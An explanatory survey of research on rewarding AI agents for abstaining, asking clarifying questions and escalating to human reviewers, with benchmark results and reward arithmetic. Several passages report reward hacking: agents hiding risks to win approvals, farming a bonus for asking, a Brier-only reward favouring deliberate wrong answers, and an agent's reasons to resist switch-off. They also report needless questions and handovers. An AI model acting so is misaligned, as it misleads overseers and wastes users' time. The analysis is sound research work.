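A reward based only on the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence earns 0.79 on average. If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, it earns the maximum of 1. The reward therefore needs another term for right answers, and Che and colleagues prove that giving this term a weight above 1 ensures that greater accuracy always raises the expected reward. RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), similarly combines correctness with a Brier score on the model's stated confidence.

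Every rollout now contains an answer and a report, so the training signal doesn't disappear as the model becomes less confident. A proper score is not enough by itself. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every report below the threshold the same score. This created a new flat region, and the learned confidence drifted to the threshold.

With a weight of 2 on correctness, coverage in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy. The confidence came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so these runs don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence accurately in words.

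### Adding the threshold after training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method, TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly, then in a separate step uses a confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. They test several estimates, including semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Another, a simple classifier called a probe, predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

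To compare TAPS with a model that learned to decline, Zhang, Wang and colleagues adjust the TAPS threshold until both answer the same share of questions, and then compare the risk. They call this matched coverage. Without it, a model that answers 5 percent of questions with 1 percent risk would look better than one that answers 80 percent with 10 percent risk, even though the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. The table shows average risk over three models and three sets of questions.

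| Method that learned to decline | Its risk | Untrained model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, declining earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, declining earns 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS did clearly better than R-Tuning, which teaches a model by example to say when it is unsure, and UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method. Against TruthRL, TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That lead came entirely from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which reasons before answering. TAPS did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models.

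TruthRL also seems to help mainly by improving the answers. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used semantic entropy to withhold some of the untrained model's answers, 84.6 percent of the withheld answers were wrong. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model had got 84.3 percent wrong, so learning to decline gave the model no advantage in choosing which questions to skip.

TAPS lets a designer change its threshold without retraining, but it also has drawbacks. Semantic entropy requires extra answers for every question, while a probe requires access to the model's internal state and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. Training for accuracy can also make the model's own confidence less reliable, so the probe must then be refitted.

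### From declining a question to handing over work

Some of these problems could also affect agents that hand work to people. In the refund example, an agent that is right 70 percent of the time earns −0.2 on average by issuing every refund and 0.2 by handing over every case. This meets the first condition for collapse, even though the agent is usually right. If a GRPO group contains only wrong refunds and handovers, the size of the handover credit also cancels out, so lowering it wouldn't weaken the push towards handing over.

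But the measured rates and the repairs may not carry over to handovers. When a model declines a factual question, the attempt ends and its reward is known. The value of a handover depends on whether the person is available, how long they take and whether they get the case right. Giving every handover the same reward can therefore be right on average but wrong for an individual case.

Agents can also take actions before they decide whether to abstain. TAPS can withhold an answer after generating it, but an agent can't take back a refund it has already sent. It has to estimate its confidence before the irreversible step, when it may have less evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues haven't tested TAPS on agents, and the search agents in AWA-RL could only read documents, so stopping left no changes half finished.

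Pan and colleagues point out that people who are unsure often ask for context or give a partial answer instead of refusing. If the reply to a clarifying question lets the agent finish the task correctly, the agent can earn the full completion reward, so training can reinforce asking without a separate reward for it.

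## How agents are trained to ask questions and hand over tasks

HiL-Bench measures whether an agent asks for details it cannot find or infer. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI took 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries from existing benchmarks and edited each one so that 3 to 5 necessary details were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One query, for example, refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions through a tool called ask_human. Agents without the tool solve at most 5 percent of the tasks, so guessing rarely works.

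Many of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of what it needs.

### How well agents ask

Ask-F1, the benchmark's summary score for questions, is calculated as follows:

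precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. Resolving the same four gaps with four questions would score 89 percent. An agent that resolves one gap with one question and guesses the rest has perfect precision but scores only 33 percent.

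The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with every detail in the task description, then with some details missing and the question tool available.

| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
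| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Scale AI's headline range for agents that must ask, 4 to 24 percent, averages results from the two kinds of task, so it doesn't show how much worse the models did on programming.

Part of the drop comes from the benchmark's design. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so a moderate weakness in asking can cause a very large fall in completion. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36 percent of the time, which is close to Claude's actual result on the database tasks.

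The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Gemini asked 6.6 per database task, but only 36 percent of them were relevant. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in a blog post also called *HiL-Bench*, report that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 9 of 20 failed database attempts when it had no way to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it had the question tool. These samples are small.

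Some newer models do much better. In December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard with 80 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 77 percent. These scores appear to average the pass rates on the two kinds of task. Changes in the testing may explain some of the rise, because the leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 percent, compared with an average of 24 percent in the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35 percent, which is lower than the older Claude Opus 4.7's 42 percent.

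Instructions can change results as much as a new model does. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, tested commercial coding agents on the same kind of task. OpenAI's Codex solved 7 percent with its default settings and 53 percent when they gave it an additional question tool and told it that it would fail unless it asked. Similar changes raised Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3 to 15 percent. Pressure to ask is bound to help on a benchmark where every task has gaps, and these tests don't measure how often the same instructions would cause needless questions about tasks without gaps.

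### A reward for each useful question

A reward for task success could in principle teach an agent to ask questions, but the agent would very rarely earn it at first. If a task is missing four details and the agent asks the right question about each one 30 percent of the time, it gets all four in fewer than 1 percent of its rollouts. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that it gets all four even once is only about 6 percent, and the agent learns nothing from a group with no successes.

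Trinh and colleagues therefore rewarded the questions themselves when they trained Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + gaps found ÷ all gaps

A question is useful if it targets a gap the agent hasn't yet resolved. An irrelevant or repeated question is useless.

Under the first two terms alone, a question with probability p of being useful has an expected reward of 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 25 percent. The last term lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds another 0.25, so a useful question earns 0.55 and the threshold falls to about 15 percent. With three gaps it is 14 percent, and with five it is 17 percent. An agent that maximized this reward would keep asking even if it expected five out of six questions to be useless.

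The reward therefore penalizes excessive questions less than Ask-F1 does. If one agent resolves all four gaps with 16 questions and another asks a single good question and stops, both have an Ask-F1 of 40 percent. But the first earns a reward of 1.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 1.0, and the second earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The reward still discourages unlimited asking, since resolving four of five gaps with 50 questions earns −2.6.

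The gate that the paper describes on the last term has no effect. It sets the term to zero when the agent finds no gaps, but the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. The paper says the gate prevents the agent from learning never to ask, but this reward discourages silence only because questions have a positive expected reward.

The reward, as the paper states it, has no term for task success, so an agent that resolves every gap and then writes no code earns as much as one that finishes the job. A reward for a working agent would need a success term, balanced against the reward for resolving gaps. If a correct result added 1, resolving all four gaps would still earn 2.2, more than twice as much.

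### Gains and transfer between kinds of task

Trinh and colleagues trained one model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested them on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. According to Elfeki and colleagues, training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks. Precision and recall both improved. The models also solved more tasks, which makes sense even without a reward for success, because the base model could presumably already write some of the queries and code once it had the details.

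The model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve alone, instead of learning rules for one kind of work. However, the same simulated colleague judged the questions in both kinds of task, so some of the transfer may come from learning to phrase questions in a way this colleague accepts. The test also had 30 tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

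The paper compares the trained models with the untrained one, but not with models trained with other reward weights or on task success alone. It shows that training on such a reward can improve how models ask questions, but not whether 0.3 and 0.1 are good weights.

### Deducting more for questions that take more effort

A wasted question costs 0.1 in HiL-Bench's reward, however much trouble it causes. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, vary the deduction with the effort of answering. They shortened bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and had a language model play a user who knows the full report. This simulated user assigns each question one of three levels of effort:

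- *Low*: the answer is in the full report.
- *Medium*: the user doesn't know, and says so after thinking about it.
- *High*: the user would have to do extra work to answer, such as inspecting the code.

The method is called PPP, and its reward is the sum of scores for productivity, proactivity and personalization. The productivity score is the task score, from 0 to 1. The proactivity score deducts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and adds 0.05 if all the questions are low-effort. The personalization score measures how well the agent follows the user's preferences, such as being asked one question at a time.

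A medium-effort question is therefore worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.1, and a high-effort question only if it raises the score by more than 0.5. Low-effort questions have no penalty, so the reward doesn't limit how many the agent asks, except through some users' preferences.

The training formula also limits each rollout's total reward to between 0 and 1, so the bonus can't raise the reward for a perfect solution, and burdensome questions can't lower the reward for a failed attempt. The question terms have their full effect only on partly successful attempts, which are common here because the main task, finding the functions that need to change, gives partial credit.

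In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues compared three versions of the reward for questions.

| Reward for questions | Questions per task | Useful | Not useful | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 51% |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 93% |

The penalties removed 96 percent of the useless questions, but also 70 percent of the useful ones. A designer who looked only at the share of questions that were useful would miss that loss. Adding the bonus of 0.05 brought back some useful questions without adding useless ones. This comparison doesn't include task scores, so it can't show whether the missing questions mattered.

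In their main experiment, which measures task scores, Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, and tested it on 488 shortened bug reports. They call a session low-effort if all the agent's questions were easy to answer. If the agent asks nothing and gets a vague report wrong, the session counts as high-effort because the user has to correct the result.

| Training | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
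|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| Without the reward for questions | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| Without the reward for preferences | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |

Training on the task score alone improved that score but barely changed the user's effort. The full reward reached nearly the same task score with far more sessions that required little effort from the user, so asking questions considerately barely reduced task completion in this case. The rewards for questions and for preferences conflicted, since removing either one improved the other's measure.

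On this task, the trained agent also asked at least one question about every vague report, up from half before training, and seldom asked about complete ones. When Sun and colleagues gave it the harder task of fixing the bugs, its success rate on vague reports rose from 29 to about 36 percent. Its success rate on complete reports fell from 55.8 to about 53 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance in a test of 100 tasks.

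### When answering early loses the most

A designer can also push an agent to ask by penalising early answers. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) do this in *When and What to Ask*, which introduces AskBench, a set of conversations built from mathematics, medical and reasoning questions. In one half, the user leaves out details that the answer depends on. In the other half, the user confidently states something false. The training reward scores each turn separately:

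| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the listed problems | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Under these weights, even a completely useless question earns 1.2 more reward than an answer on a turn meant for questions, so the model doesn't need to judge whether a question is worthwhile. That suits the training examples, which all have something missing or false, but a deployed agent also receives requests that are already clear.

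Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on questions with missing details. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 33 to 62 percent, and the share of final answers it gave only after resolving every missing detail rose from 21 to 68 percent. It kept asking questions after it had everything it needed in only 3 percent of conversations, but a second model, trained on false statements, did so in 46 percent of the conversations with false statements.

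The side effect appears on IN3, a benchmark that includes both vague and clear requests. The untrained model never asked questions when the request was clear, while the two trained models did so for 37.5 and 50 percent of clear requests. The reported shares for clear requests are all multiples of one eighth, so the test may have included as few as eight such requests, and the true rates could be quite different. An increase is still what we would expect from the weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest adjusting this tendency to fit how burdensome interaction is, but they didn't test any other weights.

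One result suggests that the training changed more than how the model asks questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the untrained model got 65 percent right, and the model trained on false statements got 99 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Learning when to ask can't easily explain this gain, because the questions already contain all the information needed to answer them.

### Rewarding what the reply adds

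HiL-Bench and AskBench both need a list of gaps for each task, which takes work to write. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, score a question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model find the right answer. Their method, CIGAsk, computes

gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

where P is the probability that the fixed copy gives to the right answer. If the reply raises this probability from 10 to 40 percent, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A reply that changes nothing has a gain of zero, and a misleading one has a negative gain. The copy stays fixed so that the scoring doesn't drift as the model changes. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own conversations, results were much worse.

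The gain can only score questions that the model asks. As with models that have stopped abstaining, training can't reinforce an action that no rollout contains. Li and colleagues therefore add a second term, based on a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let b be the model's estimate of the probability that a request is ambiguous. The expected value of this term is 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) if the model asks and −0.3b if it doesn't, so asking scores higher when b is above one third. The threshold is the same for any positive weight, so the size of the weight matters only relative to the reward for the final answer.

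The weight on the gain, also 0.3, has even less influence. CIGAsk normalises the gains separately from the other rewards, so multiplying them all by a constant makes almost no difference. Normalising also gives a helpful question a negative advantage if the other questions in its group helped more.

Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

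| Training reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and ambiguity term | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity term largely determines when the model asks a question. The gain mainly improves the content of its questions, since answers after a question scored 0.768 with the gain and 0.700 without it.

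The model asks about 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones, but only about 16 percent of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 6 in 10 of its questions would be about requests that were already clear. An agent that gets mostly clear requests should very rarely ask about them, and its designer has to weight needless questions and missed ambiguities by how often clear and ambiguous requests occur.

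The same reward gave a very different result with another starting model. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 asked questions about 81 percent of ambiguous requests and only 3 percent of clear ones. The reward weights alone therefore don't determine how an agent behaves after training.

Changing the ambiguity weight also had no consistent effect. The model asked about 68 percent of ambiguous requests at a weight of 0.1, 87 percent at 0.3 and 79 percent at 0.5. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

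### Seeking help at a guaranteed loss

An agent deciding whether to hand over a task has to compare its own chance of being right with the other party's, and account for the other party's cost. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this comparison well.

Seven open models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions that had an extra option to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point, whether from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0. The prompt included the expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for consulting. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the deduction is 0.1 points, a model should consult only when its own chance of being right is below 70 percent.

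At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, even if the expert was right. A wrong answer of its own would have earned 0, so consulting always lowered its score. The seven models still consulted on 21 to 94 percent of questions. In a shorter test of 46 models, 16 clearly consulted more than half the time at this penalty.

When the penalty for waiting rose from 0 to 0.1, four of the seven models consulted the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often, although they should have consulted less. Mentioning a wait may have drawn attention to the expert. When the prompt said that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, five of the seven models consulted more often, one of them by 23 points. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent, with no penalties, should have increased consulting by at least 42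 points but changed it by less than 6 in either direction.

The models consulted more when they were less confident, so they had some sense of when they needed help. They could also compare two numbers almost perfectly, but they had trouble combining accuracy and cost into a decision. Given only these figures and no question, they chose the better option 59 to 69 percent of the time. When You and colleagues gave them the two expected scores, this rose to between 83 and 99.7 percent. But adding such figures to real science questions made the models' own answers less accurate.

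In HiL-Bench, by contrast, the agents asked too little. But that test requires a model to notice for itself that something is missing, while You and colleagues list the expert among the answers to every question. The same model could therefore miss the gaps in its task and still call for help whenever the prompt offers it. The seven models also answered with their reasoning mode off, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before acting.

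You et al. then fine-tuned three of the models to choose the option with the higher expected score. On new questions, this reduced the points lost through poor choices by 59 to 87 percent. Training can therefore teach a model to respond to a cost stated in its prompt, so a company could update the price of its reviewers' time without retraining. But the models also became less consistent. When three offers had the same expected score but different combinations of accuracy and cost, the trained models treated them differently in 11 to 31 percent of cases, up from 5 to 10 percent. Some of this added inconsistency may be a by-product of improvement, because a model that ignored the offers entirely would be perfectly consistent.

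A simple rule outside the model also worked. In another test, eight small models could hand trivia questions to a larger one. You et al. replaced the models' own choices with a program that compared the expected scores, which raised results by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The program did as well when it used one average accuracy for each model instead of an estimate for each question. When a company knows the success rates and the cost of a handover, it may not need to train a model to make this decision. The experiment did not include coding or customer-service agents, which seldom have such figures for the case they are handling.

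### What simulated users hide

All of these training methods use simulated people, whose replies or judgments of the questions determine much of the reward. The agent therefore also learns any mistakes or simplifications in the simulation.

If a simulated user answers a good question wrongly, the agent earns little or no reward for asking and learns that asking doesn't help. Li and colleagues trained their model with three different simulated users. With GPT-4o or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the user, the trained model asked for clarification on 86 to 87 percent of ambiguous requests. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it asked on only 46 percent, and its answers were worse. In a check of eight conversations, the smallest simulated user described its own intention correctly only once. In one case, the model asked which expense the user meant, and the simulated user answered research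 and development instead of selling and administration.

Simulated users can also be stricter or more forgiving than people. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench rejects questions that are too broad and fails to recognize about one good question in eleven. When it does recognize a question, it always replies immediately with exactly the right detail. A real colleague might answer a broad question helpfully, or confidently give outdated information.

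HiL-Bench's colleague resolves only one gap per message, even if the message covers several, so the agent learns to send four separate messages instead of one list. AskBench gives the most reward to a turn that covers everything at once. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to clarify requests for long research reports, and gives full marks for form only if the agent asks one question per turn. Each team assumed something different about what people find convenient. PPP relies less on such an assumption, because its simulated users have different preferences and state them.

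In simulation, Luo and colleagues reward a question for being similar in wording and meaning to something the user wants but hasn't said. If a program flags the question as repeated or irrelevant, a penalty replaces that reward. Similarity is easier to compute than a judgment of whether the question is useful, but a question can resemble the user's unstated wish without being one the user could answer. Their agent asks questions for a fixed number of turns, so it doesn't have to decide when it has asked enough.

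The user's effort is probably the hardest thing to simulate. PPP's simulated user can label a question high-effort, but it never has to inspect any code to answer one. The labels also depend on which model plays the user, and the share of low-effort sessions for the same trained agent ranged from 75 to 89 percent when Sun and colleagues changed that model. None of these simulated users gets tired or starts approving things without reading them, as human overseers can.

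Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience, and the results were mixed. The participants worked on bug reports with the trained agent, the untrained model or GPT-5, and gave them overall scores of 3.75, 3.45 and 3.79 respectively. In 79 percent of sessions, they considered the number of questions about right. But they reported more high-effort questions from the trained agent than from the other two, although such questions had been almost absent in the simulation. Some complained that questions were generic or excessive, or that an agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide. The participants could also see the full bug report and the correct fix, which made answering easier for them than it would be for most users.

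## What escalation demands of the overseer, and when an agent has reason to defer

The benefit of asking a person depends on how often the agent asks, whereas a token costs the same however many the agent has already used. The person may be slow, tired or wrong, and each extra request leaves less attention for the others. A fixed penalty or credit for each escalation does not account for this.

### How requests compete for attention

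Suppose a shop's agent sends 20 refunds a day to a reviewer, and eight of them are wrong. The reviewer has time to read each one and catches 95 percent of the errors, or 7.6 a day. The designer then raises the handover credit to make the agent more cautious. The agent now sends 100 refunds a day, 12 of them wrong, but the reviewer skims them and catches only 60 percent of the errors, or 7.2 a day, which is fewer than before.

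This effect doesn't appear in any single rollout. Training scores each refund separately, usually with a simulated reviewer who has nothing else to do, so an extra request looks harmless. Capping the average escalation rate, as in constrained training, limits the total number of requests, but the designer still has to know how many a reviewer can read properly.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on how oversight declines. It describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to them. It also cites studies of two biases: people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view. An approval request encourages both biases because it presents the agent's decision first.

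In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, even experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. A reviewer who relies on those tests adds little if the reward is already based on their results.

Escalating too rarely also causes problems. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does alone, the less practice its operator has when the system needs help. An agent that escalates one case a month may reach someone who no longer knows the work well enough to judge it. A fixed penalty per request can't account for this, because fewer requests always mean a smaller penalty.

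Mitchell and colleagues argue from existing studies and add no experiment. They consider the objection that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but some of the evidence is developers' own accounts, and some comes from tasks such as essay writing. It supports the direction of the effect better than any particular size, so a designer can't use it to set a safe number of requests per day.

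### When approval becomes the reward

Companies may also use approvals from deployment as a training signal. Suppose people approve 70 percent of requests that state a risk plainly and 95 percent of requests that leave it out. If each approval earns a reward of 1, training favours leaving the risk out. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as reward hacking in which the agent exploits the human scorer. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it gets worse as reviewers tire, because they approve confident summaries more readily.

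They suggest auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, such as how many "canaries" (known errors planted among the requests) the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted wrong refunds, the shop knows that about one wrong refund in five gets past review. Adding some correct refunds would show how often the reviewer rejects good ones.

These figures can also be used as the helper's reliability in Shaikh's escalation threshold. In the refund example, replacing a perfect reviewer with one who is right 80 percent of the time lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, so the agent should handle more cases itself. The shop may prefer to rest or replace the reviewer instead. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break, a rotation or retraining when reviewers miss canaries.

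### A robot that learns when an alert helps

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to consider how useful its human operator is. The robot explores tunnel-like spaces and sometimes gets stuck. It can continue alone or alert the remote operator, who may place a waypoint to guide it out.

The training used recordings of 134 simulated missions, with extra interventions generated by a model of human operators. Besides choosing when to alert, the network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would follow an intervention. The reward had these terms:

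- *Exploration*: +1 for a step that uncovers new area, −1 otherwise.
- *Alert with an intervention*: between 6 and 11 if the robot then makes progress, −1 if it doesn't.
- *Alert without an intervention*: −1 if the robot makes progress anyway, +1 if it stays stuck.

Considered one step at a time, these weights heavily favour alerts. If the operator responds, an alert is worthwhile when the response has more than roughly a 30 percent chance of producing progress, even if the robot would certainly have progressed alone. Yet the trained robot used alerts fairly sparingly. The penalty for alerts that operators rightly ignored may have contributed to this, as may the training method, which discourages choices that are rare in the recordings.

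Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found nothing new for 10. They modelled novice and expert operators on data from 27 people and simulated 50 missions for each group.

| Simulated operator | Alerts | Area explored | Recovery time | Area per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Fixed rule | 190 m² | 101 s | 4.7 m² |
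| Novice | Learned | 217 m² | 41 s | 16.7 m² |
| Expert | Fixed rule | 199 m² | 71 s | 8.3 m² |
| Expert | Learned | 232 m² | 29 s | 21.1 m² |

Both groups benefited. To check that the operators caused the progress, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more when an operator intervened.

They then had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in three ten-minute sessions. The participants also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time. In the table, an alert counts as successful if it led to an intervention and then to progress. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more demanding work.

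| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Successful alerts | – | 47% | 63% |
| Perceived workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found supervision hardest when the robot never alerted them, because they had to keep watching for trouble themselves. A reward that only deducted for alerts would have pushed the robot towards never alerting. Well-timed alerts reduced the workload, and some participants described them as useful reminders while they were busy with the other task.

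The participants were mostly novices, so the evidence about experts comes from simulated operators, who always responded immediately. Ten-minute sessions can't show how attention changes over a working day. The area the robot explored after each intervention was also a convenient measure of success. An office agent would need an equivalent, such as whether the reviewer's decision turned out to be right.

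### The off-switch game

An agent also needs a reason to let someone overrule it. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with the off-switch game, in which a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose an agent is considering deleting a company's old customer accounts. The deletion is worth 10 if the owner wants it and −10 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants the deletion, so acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the agent asks, and the owner always decides correctly, the deletion happens only when the owner wants it. Asking is then worth 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting without asking.

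| Chance that the owner wants the deletion | Act | Ask, owner never errs | Ask, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The gain from asking shrinks as the owner makes more mistakes and as the agent becomes more certain, and it disappears when the agent is 100 percent certain. With these numbers, asking beats acting only if the owner's error rate is lower than the agent's chance of being wrong. An agent that is 90 percent sure should therefore not defer to someone who errs 20 percent of the time.

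The arithmetic is the same as for the unreliable order lookup in the refund example, but here the agent is unsure about its goal, and the person's decision is evidence about that goal. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes the result as holding only if the agent is uncertain about what it should value and treats the human's choice as information about that. It also cites later work by Garber and colleagues, which found that even an agent with the right goals can have reason to resist being switched off if it knows something the human doesn't. In the example, an agent that has seen a complete backup might expect the owner to block a harmless deletion.

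An agent that wrongly believes it knows the owner's wishes has no incentive to ask, although it is the agent that most needs correcting. The off-switch game therefore shows when deferring is rational for the agent, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will defer when its designer would want it to.

### A bonus for escalating

A designer can reproduce this incentive in training by scoring what happens after the person decides. The simulated owner's wishes must vary between rollouts and stay hidden from the agent. Asking then earns more reward only when the answer improves the result.

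A fixed bonus for asking, by contrast, rewards requests even when the agent has no doubt to resolve. Suppose each request earns 3 on top of the reward for the result. An agent that is certain the owner wants the deletion then earns 13 for asking and 10 for acting without asking. Even if the owner wrongly blocks 20 percent of good deletions, asking earns 11 on average, while the owner loses 2 on average plus the time spent answering. The agent can earn still more by splitting one deletion into ten requests. HiL-Bench's reward limits this by rewarding only useful questions, but that requires a way to judge usefulness.

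The 0.2 credit for a handover in the refund example is harder to exploit because it replaces the reward for the result instead of adding to it. An agent that is certain that a refund is correct earns 1 by issuing it, so it has no reason to hand the case over.

A bonus for asking can still help early in training, when the agent may never ask otherwise. The designer could reduce the bonus to zero once requests appear in the rollouts, as Moonshot did with its bonuses for parallel work.

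### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision by a human who is paying attention. Overman and Bayati extend it to a series of decisions and let the human choose whether to pay attention. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to trust or oversee:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
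|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't stop an agent that chooses to act. They leave out forced intervention to study what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily.

A switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent provably can't harm the human if two conditions hold. The first is that the game between them has a shared "potential", a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes policy. Each player's expected reward is then the potential plus a private part that the player's own choices can't affect. The second, the ask-burden condition, is that the human's private part doesn't fall when the agent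 acts instead of asking, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

The proof is that if acting raises the agent's expected reward, it must raise the potential by the same amount. The human also gains that amount, and the ask-burden condition ensures that the private part of the human's reward does not fall.

Bainbridge's irony gives a reason to doubt the second condition. If regular requests keep a reviewer practised and alert, the reviewer benefits from being asked. An agent that stops asking can then improve its own score while making the reviewer less able to help later.

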